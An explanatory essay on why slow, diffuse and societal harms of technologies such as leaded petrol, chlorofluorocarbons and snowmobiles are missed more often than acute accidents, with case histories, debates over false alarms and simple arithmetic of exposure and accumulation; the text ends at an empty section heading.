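# Why diffuse, cumulative and societal harms of new technologies are missed more often than acute accidents

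## Acute harms, diffuse harms and the ways a harm can be missed

New technologies can harm people suddenly, as when a boiler bursts or a reactor burns, or over decades, as millions of people breathe slightly dirtier air or change how they drive and work. Writers on technological risk have long suspected that societies notice and manage sudden harms better. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2016) wrote that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and its harms "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective".

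Thirty years earlier, in *Managing Technological Hazards*, a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), Robert Kates observed that the United States had good counts of the acute damage from cars but poor counts of the chronic damage from toxic chemicals. The chronic damage was poorly counted either because scientists did not understand the causes or because the effects had yet to appear. Even so, he thought Americans' concern had already shifted from visible smog and raw sewage toward low concentrations of toxic pollutants. How well people measure a harm does not determine whether they worry about it or act on it.

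A few terms recur in this literature. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as asbestos fiber. Exposure is people's contact with a hazard, and it depends on how many people encounter it, how much they take in and for how long. Latency is the time between exposure and visible harm. The background rate is how often an outcome occurs without the technology in question. For example, some people who were never exposed to asbestos still get lung cancer. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has many uses across different parts of life, so its effects depend heavily on what people choose to do with it.

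### Four properties of a harm

Acute harm comes from a discrete event with a clear start, identifiable victims and a traceable cause. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly across many people that no single case stands out. Cumulative harm builds up from many exposures or acts, each negligible alone, as when fishing boats together empty a sea of fish. Societal harm damages institutions, shared resources or common practices, beyond any injuries to individuals, such as a lasting loss of public trust in food safety. "Slow harm" here means harm that is diffuse, cumulative or societal and has no single triggering event.

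Societal harm can also arrive fast. The International Risk Governance Council's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) uses the term systemic risk for threats to the systems society depends on. Its examples include the rapid spread of the SARS virus and cascading power grid failures, as well as climate change.

These harms differ in how quickly they set in, how widely they are spread across victims, how far they depend on people's behavior, and how easily investigators can trace their cause. Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) had already described hazards by several properties in *The nature of technological hazard*, replacing the single risk number with a profile of physical, biological and social descriptors.

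Behavior is the least familiar of the four. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer through atmospheric chemistry, whatever the people who release them intend. But a smartphone's effect on road safety or on teenagers' social lives depends almost entirely on how people use it. Parson expected this dependence to be strongest where an innovation opens a wide range of uses, especially where some of those uses bring a benefit now but harm later, or a private benefit but harm to other people. He placed artificial intelligence in an even harder group of technologies, those defined so loosely that one name covers many different activities and risks.

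In a factory explosion the four properties line up. The onset is sudden, the victims are few and known, the physics matters more than anyone's habits, and an inquiry can find the faulty valve. Elsewhere they come apart:

- Asbestos disease is slow, often appearing decades after a worker breathed the fibers, yet each victim is a particular patient with a diagnosis. Even so, Kates listed asbestos among the substances whose victims faced uncertainty over both cause and responsibility when they sought compensation.
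- Ozone depletion spreads its harm over the whole planet, but chemists traced it to one family of gases.
- A car crash is sudden and its victims have names, yet the cause of a rise in crashes can lie in a policy that no police report mentions. American students who took driver training at school had somewhat safer records than untrained ones. The courses came with a widespread lowering of the licensing age, however, so there were more young drivers on the road and their total accident toll went up.
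- Flood defenses join a sudden event to a slow change in behavior. The river works that the United States built from 1936 made floods rarer and smaller. They also encouraged people to build on the floodplains, and the country ended up with fewer floods and greater damage.

"Acute" and "slow" are therefore labels for groups of similar cases. A harm can start suddenly but have a toll that builds slowly and can't be traced to its cause, as in the best-known nuclear accident.

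### Coal power and Chernobyl

Parson compared the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster with the ordinary operation of coal plants. The fire and meltdown in Soviet Ukraine killed roughly 35 people soon afterward and were projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, down from 23,600 in 2004, according to an estimate he took from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. Parson reasoned that if the United States had replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, with Soviet operators and emergency procedures, it could have had up to three such disasters a year and still had fewer deaths. Three accidents would kill about 12,000 people, at 4,000 deaths each.

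Both sides of the comparison are estimates, and both have changed. The Chernobyl figure comes from a forum of eight United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments. Parson applied it to some five million people with lower exposures, but WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) ties the 4,000 deaths to the roughly 600,000 people with the highest doses (emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas). A later WHO study, summarized in UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, raised the projection to as many as 9,000 excess cancer deaths. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2005) noted that some experts had long expected tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths. It also quoted a Russian nuclear safety official who thought the forum's number was exaggerated and expected about 100 deaths in Russia, with similar tolls in Ukraine and Belarus.

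For coal, newer evidence mostly suggests a higher death toll than earlier estimates did. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) modeled how fine particles from the sulfur dioxide of 480 power plants spread across the country. It compared exposure in each postal area with death records from Medicare, the public health insurance program, for Americans aged 65 and over. The added risk of death was about 2.1 times as high for coal particles as for fine particles in general, whereas earlier studies had assumed the two were equally dangerous. The study attributed 460,000 deaths to coal particles between 1999 and 2020, averaging more than 43,000 a year up to 2007. For 2011 it estimated 15,000 deaths, or 13,000 with a second atmospheric model, which is close to the older figure for 2010 even though it excludes everyone under 65.

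That total falls to 200,000 with an older risk figure for particles of all kinds, and rises to 790,000 with exposures adjusted to match sulfate monitors. The link between coal pollution and mortality is statistical, so some unmeasured difference between places could account for part of it. However, mortality fell more where coal pollution fell more.

The comparison holds for 2010 on either United Nations projection, though at 9,000 deaths per accident the thought experiment becomes one Chernobyl a year instead of three. It would not hold for 2020, because pollution controls and plant closures had by then cut the annual toll among older Americans to about 1,600. These numbers also can't show which source of power is safer per unit of electricity, since they compare a national fleet with a single accident. They do show that a harm can kill more people than a famous catastrophe without causing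 a single death that a doctor could attribute to it.

Most of Chernobyl's projected toll is just as hard to detect. By mid-2005, WHO counted fewer than 50 deaths directly attributable to radiation from the accident. About a quarter of the 600,000 most exposed people, some 150,000, would die of cancer anyway. The projected 4,000 additional deaths would raise that number by only about 3%, an increase that WHO expected to be "difficult to observe". Yet investigators did find about 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, mainly among people who were children or adolescents in 1986. Many of the children had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Nearly all the patients survived. These cases were about as numerous as the projected deaths but easier to detect, largely because the background rate of thyroid cancer in children is so low.

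A harm can be easier to notice when it causes a rare disease than when it adds cases of a common one. Turkish blood specialists noticed that shoemakers who used benzene as a solvent were developing aplastic anemia, a rare failure of the bone marrow. The International Risk Governance Council warned that when a new technology raises the risk of a common disease, clinicians may not recognize the early cases and epidemiologists may struggle to detect the rise.

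### Three ways of missing a harm

A harm can be missed in three ways. In a failure of foresight, nobody names it. In a failure of selection, someone names it, but it stays off the list that guides action or sits near the bottom. In a failure of response, it is on the list but nobody follows it up.

The British epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, involved all three. The disease was new to science when it appeared in cattle in 1986, and nobody had predicted it. But the practice of turning carcasses into animal feed was already known to risk spreading disease. A royal commission had recommended minimum processing standards for the plants in 1979 for that reason, and the incoming government withdrew the proposed rules. After the epidemic began, the authorities banned feeding this meal to cattle and using certain offal in human food. But they delayed the feed ban by five weeks, enforced the offal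 ban laxly, and exempted tissues that were commercially valuable or costly to remove. By September 2009 the human form of the disease had killed 165 people, according to the International Risk Governance Council.

Slow harms often go unforeseen. Parson found that nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century arose after scientists discovered that an activity or material everyone had thought benign was doing damage by a previously unknown mechanism. Car exhaust turned into smog in sunlight, pesticides accumulated up the food chain, and chlorofluorocarbons destroyed ozone. Sometimes nobody had checked for harm. Kates cited a 1984 National Research Council study which found that even minimal toxicity data existed for only a third of drugs and pesticides and a fifth of the chemicals in commerce. Sudden harms can also go unforeseen. Kates estimated that hazardous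 surprises came about twice a year worldwide, and his examples ranged from AIDS to the gas disaster at Bhopal, suicide truck bombs and poisoned painkillers. Scientists hypothesized nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling of the climate after a nuclear war, only some forty years after Hiroshima.

A harm can also be missed less conspicuously, when information about it exists but plays no part in decisions. *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten* (Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén, 2011) sorts such information by whether the public could in principle obtain it, and by whether people set it aside deliberately or lost it by accident. A divided bureaucracy can produce these gaps without bad faith. Officials responsible for consumer safety may treat ecological damage as irrelevant, while those responsible for the environment may omit harm to people. Some risk lists exclude a whole class of harm by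 design. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, leaves out "chronic" risks (Cabinet Office, *About the National Risk Register*).

Authorities can fail to act on warnings for generations. People recognized asbestos as harmful in 1898, yet more than a century later some countries still regulated it incompletely or not at all. Leaded petrol, which drew health warnings in the 1920s, stayed on sale for decades. The North Sea herring fishery is unusual because the same warning came twice. During the 1960s the spawning stock fell fast and young fish made up as much as 80% of some catches, but regulators did not act and the fishery collapsed in 1975–76. When the signs returned in 1995, the authorities cut fishing quickly, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. The International Risk Governance Council credited the memory of the collapse and, perhaps more, the small number of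 companies involved, which were well financed and able to plan ahead.

Other writers divide the process similarly. The council separates ten deficits in assessing risks from thirteen in managing them. In an article that West summarized in *Best In Brief*, the management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman proposed three steps for avoiding predictable surprises: recognition, prioritization and mobilization.

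Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Earlier research on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere might have exposed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons sooner, but more research would have done little for asbestos workers in countries that already had the evidence. The same harm can also involve one failure at first and another later. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that society knows too little about a young technology to control it well, and that by the time its effects are clear, people have acquired a stake in it and resist control. Long latency makes this worse because an industry can grow for decades before the first victims appear.

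Hindsight makes missed warnings look clearer than they were. In 2000 Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned its chairman about abusive lending in the market for subprime mortgages, the loans at the root of the financial crisis of 2007–08. Few experts, if any, foresaw a crisis on that scale, so this is a less clear failure of selection than it now looks. Other warnings turn out to be wrong. After rats on very high doses of the sweetener saccharin developed bladder cancer in the 1970s, Canada banned it as a food additive and the United States required a warning label. Later research found no consistent evidence that it increased cancer in people, and in 2000 the United States removed it from its official list of carcinogens.

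## What the history of technology shows about which harms were missed

The evidence that people miss slow harms more often than acute ones consists mostly of individual histories. Leaded petrol, refrigerants and snowmobiles each solved a practical problem, then did damage through ordinary use rather than through accidents. People missed the damage in different ways, though some people foresaw the harm from leaded petrol.

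### Leaded petrol

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a combustion fault that limited their power. Petrol containing it went on sale in February 1923. By then a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, had warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found that an official there opposed an investigation because it might take a year and because ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, the service's head, asked the manufacturers about health effects, Midgley answered that they had no experimental data, but that he expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

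The first deaths from leaded gasoline were among factory workers. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers in a unit at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the fuel "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned it. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for that research, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, had obtained the right to approve any publication.

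In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a one-day conference of scientists, manufacturers, health officials and labor representatives. The US Public Health Service's proceedings (1925) record a calculation by Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson. He started with the carbon monoxide level in New York's streets, about one part in 10,000, and worked out how much lead would accompany it if the cars burned leaded petrol. A man breathing that air for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One toxicologist had estimated that twice that amount, taken daily, would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Henderson added that many painters and printers already carried as much lead as their bodies could handle, so even a small extra dose could make large numbers ill.

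That spring he also predicted that the poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Other scientists shared his concern. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, said a factory could take precautions but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" Another speaker complained that the first hint of a new chemical hazard almost always came from a human catastrophe, and that deaths were a poor measure of the danger.

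Other evidence favored the additive. Henry Vaughan, a health official in Detroit, reported on interviews with 170 people who had handled the additive or the finished fuel for an average of 11 months. Nine had been ill, but he could not link any of the illnesses to the fuel. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and argued that only proof of harm, not fear, could justify giving it up. The company had already suspended sales, and the conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of seven experts to report by the following January.

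The committee's investigators examined 252 adult men, most of them in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, where leaded petrol had been used longest. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes a careful design for its time. The physicians compared 77 men who drove on leaded petrol with 36 who drove on ordinary petrol. They also compared 57 garage workers and fuel handlers exposed to leaded petrol with 21 who were not. To check that their tests worked, they included 61 men from two factories with a known lead hazard. The examiners did not know which group a man belonged to. They looked for symptoms, measured the lead in each man's feces, and counted red blood cells with dark specks (stippling), which lead can cause.

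The two groups of drivers had nearly identical results. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol appeared to have absorbed slightly more lead than those who did not. More than 80% of the factory men excreted lead above a certain level, compared with about 15% of the garage workers who handled leaded petrol. Neither the drivers nor the garage workers showed clear symptoms of poisoning.

However, the typical exposure was only about two years, and the study included no women or children. The comparison was also poorly suited to detecting a diffuse harm, because both groups of drivers worked in a city where leaded petrol had been on general sale. It could detect the extra lead from driving a leaded car, but not the lead that everyone breathed in from traffic.

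In January 1926 the committee found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations governed its distribution and use. Its members acknowledged that they had studied few men for a short time, and that conditions might change if use became widespread. They said longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They urged that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that the Surgeon General ask Congress for money to continue it.

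The government did not continue the research on leaded gasoline. Rosner and Markowitz found that the Ethyl Corporation and scientists it employed carried out the later studies. Robert Kehoe, who led that work, wrote that because there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies. The Public Health Service drafted regulations for manufacture, mixing, sale and garages, which capped the lead in each gallon but not the total released into the air. No state adopted them, though the manufacturers agreed to follow them voluntarily.

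In 1958 the industry asked to raise the cap on tetraethyl lead by a third. The Surgeon General convened a second committee, whose findings appear in the US Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959). American use of the additive had grown from 700,000 pounds in 1924 to 510 million in 1956. The committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926, because measurements of lead in people's bodies since then would have allowed a more objective decision. It noted that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit. Even so, it concluded that the available data did not point to a significant increase in the hazard, and accepted the higher cap with conditions.

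The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning, according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013). By the mid-1970s, cars in both regions were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Scientists now associate even low exposure in childhood with reduced cognition and attention, and have found no safe threshold. *Lead in petrol* (1990) describes annual American surveys from 1976 in which the decline in average blood lead closely matched the decline in leaded petrol use.

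The main failure was that no public body ran the study the committee had said was needed. Part of the failure was also in choosing which harms to regulate, since the draft regulations covered workplaces and the handling of the fuel but left out lead in street air. Foresight was less of a problem, because Henderson had predicted the route of exposure, the cumulative effect and even the political delay, although the eventual harm to children was subtler than the poisoning he described.

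### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Midgley's next major invention, by contrast, was meant to remove an acute danger. Refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, some of them also flammable, and leaks killed people in their homes. Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne chose chlorofluorocarbons, compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, as a replacement. In 1930, to show the American Chemical Society that one of these compounds was neither toxic nor flammable, Midgley inhaled it and breathed out over a candle, which went out.

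Thomas Midgley had given a similar demonstration of tetraethyl lead in 1924, washing his hands in it before reporters, though he had needed a long vacation the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The refrigerant demonstration was less misleading, because chlorofluorocarbons hardly reacted with anything and were far safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced.

The same stability caused the later damage. Most gases that people release into the air soon react with other chemicals or wash out in the rain. Chlorofluorocarbons do neither, so they last for decades and gradually drift up into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the planet's ozone. There, intense ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a two-step cycle:

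Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. A gas present only in trace amounts can therefore thin the layer that shields life from ultraviolet light.

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland identified this mechanism in a 1974 *Nature* paper, more than forty years after Midgley's demonstration. A year earlier, James Lovelock and two colleagues had reported measuring the gases in air over the Atlantic and judged that the amounts posed no conceivable hazard, which was reasonable if the only worry was that someone might breathe them. Even the 1974 theory missed part of the problem. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models of the time had not predicted, because they left out reactions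 on the surfaces of polar cloud particles.

Failing to anticipate the harm from chlorofluorocarbons was a clear failure of foresight. The engineers of 1930 checked for the harms they knew about, poisoning and fire, and correctly found little risk of either. A longer list of questions would probably not have helped, since nobody yet understood what chlorine does in the stratosphere. Governments began restricting the gases within a few years of the discovery that chlorine destroys ozone there, and a treaty followed in 1987. The response to lead was much slower, even though people had known since ancient times that it was poisonous.

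### Snowmobiles and reindeer

The third harm depended on how people organized their lives. The Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in the far north of Finland, kept semi-domesticated reindeer for meat, hides, transport and income. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto was studying the community when snowmobiles arrived in the early 1960s, and he described the results in *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973). A trip to the shops that had taken days by reindeer sled now took hours, and within a decade nearly every household had a snowmobile.

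Herders also used the machines to round up reindeer. People on skis had previously spent long periods close to the herds and kept them fairly tame. The fast, noisy machines frightened the reindeer and made them wilder and harder to manage, and Pelto thought the stress reduced the number of calves. Meanwhile, families needed cash for the machine, fuel and repairs, and selling reindeer was one of the few ways to get it. The average herd fell from about 50 animals per household to about a dozen. Many families gave up herding, and a few came to own most of the remaining reindeer. The once fairly equal community became divided, and more people depended on wages or state support.

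Pelto studied one small community and had no matched group without snowmobiles. Herding in the region was already changing, so he could not cleanly separate the snowmobile's effect from other causes. Still, the sequence he described is plausible, and no one could have seen it by looking at a single purchase. Each family had good reason to buy a snowmobile, especially once its neighbors had one.

This was also a failure of foresight, but unlike in the ozone case, predicting the harm required no new science. Someone who knew both reindeer herding and the household economy might have worked out much of it beforehand. But a manufacturer had no reason to investigate, and no public body was responsible for doing so.

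### How often researchers look for bad consequences

The communication scholar Everett Rogers used the snowmobile story in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard work on how new ideas and products spread. He concluded from cases like it that an innovation's undesirable, indirect and unanticipated consequences usually go together, as do its desirable, direct and anticipated ones. His other main example was the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in Australia. Missionaries gave steel axes to women and young men, who had previously had to borrow stone axes from the older men. The missionaries foresaw that steel would cut better, but not that the gifts would undermine the elders' authority and the trading relationships built around stone.

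Rogers's claim fits the snowmobile and the refrigerant. Leaded petrol fits only in part, because several experts anticipated the street pollution, an undesirable side effect. The New Jersey deaths don't fit well either, because they resulted directly from handling the concentrated compound.

Conclusions drawn from innovations that spread are also biased, because a developer who foresees a serious harm may redesign the product or abandon it, and the harm then never happens. The consequences left for historians to study will disproportionately be ones nobody expected, even if people are generally good at anticipating trouble.

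Rogers complained that his field had a "pro-innovation bias", meaning that researchers assumed an innovation was good and asked only how to spread it faster. By his count, about 0.2% of diffusion studies dealt with consequences of any kind. In *Unintended and Undesirable Consequences of Innovation* (2009), Karl-Erik Sveiby and colleagues at the Hanken School of Economics found that only about one in a thousand research articles on innovation addressed its undesirable consequences.

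That figure measures only what scholars of innovation write about. Toxicologists, epidemiologists and ecologists routinely study the bad effects of technology, but few of them would label their papers as research on innovation. The count also doesn't separate acute harms from slow ones. Still, it suggests that the people best placed to study a new product's effects on work, status and custom rarely look for damage, so harms like the snowmobile's would be especially likely to be missed.

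### Ignored warnings and false alarms

The largest collection of relevant histories comes from the European Environment Agency. Its first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies, including asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added many more, among them leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. Most of these harms developed slowly or appeared after a long delay, and the case studies repeatedly found that there had been enough evidence to act much earlier.

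The collection can't show how often this happens, because the editors mostly chose cases in which warnings led to no preventive action. They left out most warnings that led to prompt action and most that turned out to be mistaken. Specialists wrote the chapters, but some had long been personally involved in the disputes they covered.

The selection of cases also affects the explanations. The European Environment Agency recalled in the second volume that the preface to the first had singled out the absence of political will as an especially important factor in these histories. That finding is to be expected from a collection built around known warnings, whereas one built around surprises would point toward ignorance.

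Critics of precaution objected that the agency had left out cases where governments regulated risks that didn't exist. The first volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm.

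A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that never led to regulation, cases in which critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or cases in which reducing one risk had increased another.

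Only four passed both tests: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation, and the measures against a corn disease. The swine flu campaign led to some deaths. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a response to the original journal version of the review, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the review labeled many highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm. For example, it sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value.

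The count of four also depends on the definition of a regulatory false alarm, which excludes scares that governments ignored. The claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism is therefore not among the four, although it is an obvious example of people predicting a harm that never arrived.

The count is even harder for slow harms. A substance suspected of poisoning people within a day can be cleared quickly, but one suspected of causing cancer may need decades of follow-up before anyone can be highly confident that it is safe. Hansen and Tickner placed mobile phones among the unsettled cases partly because studies of short-term use could not rule out effects after more than ten years. A false alarm about a slow harm may therefore stay in the unsettled third for a very long time.

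The 88 cases also came from the literature on overregulation, mostly from a few books and articles. Neither these cases nor the agency's own histories were a sample of all warnings.

### Slow harms foreseen, acute harms missed

Other cases contradict the claimed pattern. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, used his Nobel lecture in December 1945 to warn about antibiotic resistance. Microbes exposed to too little penicillin in the laboratory had become resistant, and he feared the same would happen in patients once anyone could buy the drug in a shop. He imagined a man who treats his sore throat with too small a dose, breeds resistant bacteria and passes them to his wife, who dies because penicillin no longer works.

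Antibiotic resistance is a cumulative harm that depends on the behavior of millions of people, and Fleming predicted it just as penicillin was coming into wide civilian use. He warned about underdosing by careless patients, but heavy use by doctors and farmers has mattered at least as much.

Acute harms can also surprise experts. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two broke up in flight over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, until the cabin split at the corner of an opening. Each flight had stretched the metal slightly, and small cracks had grown until the cabin burst.

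The designers knew about metal fatigue and tested for it, but they reached the wrong conclusion because they had previously subjected their test section to unusually high pressure. This strengthened the metal around the weak points and made the section last far longer than the cabins of the aircraft in service.

People also sometimes predict too many societal harms. The psychologist Amy Orben described this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Her paper opens with an American pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. People had similar fears about novels before that, and later about television, video games and social media.

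Orben divided the cycle into four stages. A new technology becomes popular with young people and causes alarm. Politicians respond by handing the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, because little theory carries over from the last panic. A newer technology arrives before they reach firm answers, and attention moves to it.

Her account is good evidence that people readily imagine diffuse, societal harms, at least when the technology is entertainment and the supposed victims are children. It is weaker evidence that the fears were wrong. If research moves too slowly to settle each question, as she argued, many of these predictions were never properly tested. Radio dramas did not produce a generation of addicts, but a panic can fade even when the harm is real, because people get used to it.

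### What remains of the pattern

No study appears to have properly tested whether people miss slow harms more often than acute ones. Such a test would start with a set of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers would list every harm that people had predicted when each technology appeared, and every substantial harm that followed. They could then compare the share of slow harms that nobody had predicted with the same share for acute harms. They would also need to know what share of the predictions of each kind of harm failed to come true.

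It would be difficult to count accurately how often people predicted the harms of new technologies. Someone would have to decide whether a vague warning counts as a prediction and how long to wait before calling it false. The count would also omit any slow harm that scientists had still not detected, so even a careful count could make people's foresight look better than it was.

Without such a count, the claim that people usually fail to foresee slow harms has only weak support. People seem most likely to miss a slow harm when it works through an undiscovered mechanism, as with chlorofluorocarbons, or through changes in daily life that no specialist is studying, as with the snowmobile. When the hazard is already familiar, someone often points out the slow harm early.

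Once a technology is in use, an unexpected acute harm tends to be noticed and corrected within months or a few years. A slow harm can continue for decades, whether or not anyone predicted it. Investigators reproduced the Comet's failure within months of the second crash. Fleming warned about antibiotic resistance, but it still spread around the world.

Leaded petrol offers the best comparison, because the same product caused both acute and diffuse harm and the same officials dealt with both. The factory deaths led to a halt in sales within about seven months and then to strict handling procedures. By 1959 the US Public Health Service knew of no clinical lead poisoning from making, mixing or using the additive since the 1926 rules, apart from deaths and illnesses among people who cleaned storage tanks. It relied heavily on the industry for this information, so the true record may have been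 worse. But it still had no baseline measurement of lead in the general public's bodies, 33 years after its own experts had asked for the research to continue.

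## How mass adoption turns small effects into large harms

The physicians who examined drivers and garage workers for lead in the 1920s looked for harm in each man individually. Most product testing still works this way, as when an engineer crashes one car or a drug company gives a medicine to a few thousand volunteers. Such tests are good at finding large harms to individuals, but they can miss a harm that is tiny for each user or takes decades to build up. They can't detect a harm that arises only when many people use the same thing.

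### The arithmetic of exposure

A simple multiplication gives the harm from a widely used product:

total harm = people exposed × chance of harm per person × severity of each harm

A product test can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, but the number of people exposed depends on how well the product sells. Suppose a device seriously injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 volunteers would produce 0.3 injuries on average, and about three in four such trials would have no injuries. If 100 million people bought the device, it would seriously injure about 10,000 of them.

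In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large group at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. If 1 million people each have a 1 in 100 chance of falling ill, about 10,000 will. If another 100 million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, about 100,000 will, though each person's risk is only a tenth as high. The risk of having a baby with Down syndrome, for example, rises with the mother's age, but where most women have children young, younger mothers have most of the affected babies.

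Rose saw that this makes it hard to persuade people to take preventive measures. Halving the risk in the smaller group would prevent 5,000 cases and lower each member's risk by 1 in 200. Cutting the risk in the larger group by a tenth would prevent 10,000 cases but lower each member's risk by only 1 in 10,000, and few people would give up a convenient habit for that. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part.

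The larger group does not always have more cases. If only 5 million people had the lower risk, there would be 5,000 cases among them, half as many as in the small group. Benefits also grow with the number of users, so a large total harm does not by itself show that a product does more harm than good. The formula also provides no way to weigh severity, for example to decide how many hours of minor annoyance are as bad as one death.

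The formula also treats each person's risk as fixed, but for many slow harms the risk changes with how many other people use the product or how long each person has used it.

### Harm that builds up

Some substances stay in the environment long after people release them. The total amount present is a stock, like water in a bath with the tap running and the drain open. Each year it changes by the inflow minus whatever breaks down or washes away:

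yearly change in stock = inflow − (removal rate × stock)

Suppose factories release 100 tonnes of a gas every year and natural processes remove 2% of the stock annually, roughly the rate for one of the main chlorofluorocarbons. The stock stops growing at 5,000 tonnes, because 2% of 5,000 is 100. If the stock starts at zero, then after *t* years it is

stock = 5,000 × (1 − e^(−0.02*t*))

| Years of steady release | Stock (tonnes) | Share of final level |
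|---|---|---|
| 5 | 480 | 10% |
| 10 | 910 | 18% |
| 35 | 2,520 | 50% |
| 100 | 4,320 | 86% |

The gas therefore takes about 35 years to reach half its final level. Researchers who measured the stock correctly over five years would find only a tenth of what the same factories would eventually cause. If natural processes instead removed half the gas each year, the stock would be near its final level within a few years, and the same five-year study would give a good estimate of that level.

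Growing sales make early measurements even more misleading. If releases double every ten years, the stock eventually stays at about 11 times each year's release. If governments then froze releases at that year's level, the stock would keep rising until it equaled 50 years of releases, about four and a half times its size at the freeze.

Some stocks do no damage until they pass a threshold. In the first example, suppose the gas is harmless below 2,000 tonnes. The stock would reach that level after about 25 years, and anyone who looked for damage before then would find none. If people took another 20 years to agree to stop, the stock would have reached about 3,000 tonnes. It would then take roughly 20 more years to fall back below the threshold, even with no new releases.

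Edward Parson was fairly optimistic about known kinds of pollution. He observed in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators usually start late and then catch up, partly because the case for control becomes easier to win as an activity grows. But he would call this pattern a success only if nature was "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that it did not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. Those outcomes are much more likely when an activity slowly drains a stock that has a threshold than when it produces smoke that clears within a week.

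### Small decisions and results nobody chose

Habits and purchases can also add up to large harms. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called such outcomes the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Travelers went by car, bus or plane whenever that suited them better, and the remaining ticket sales did not cover the railway's costs. But the train was the only dependable way in and out of town in bad weather. People who rarely rode it might have paid something to keep it available, but ticket sales did not measure that willingness.

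Suppose 20,000 residents would each have paid $30 a year to keep the train as a fallback, and the service lost $400,000 a year. The train would have been worth $600,000 a year to the town, more than it cost to keep, but the town lost it anyway. Nobody asked the residents whether they wanted a railway when they chose how to make each trip, and the car may have been the sensible choice every time.

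The argument shows that customers' satisfaction is poor evidence about the combined effect of their choices. The Sámi families who bought snowmobiles, for example, could all have been happy with them. The argument does not show that every service people abandon was worth saving, because the amounts are invented and, with a lower value per resident, closing the line would have been the right result.

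### A loss of variety among writers

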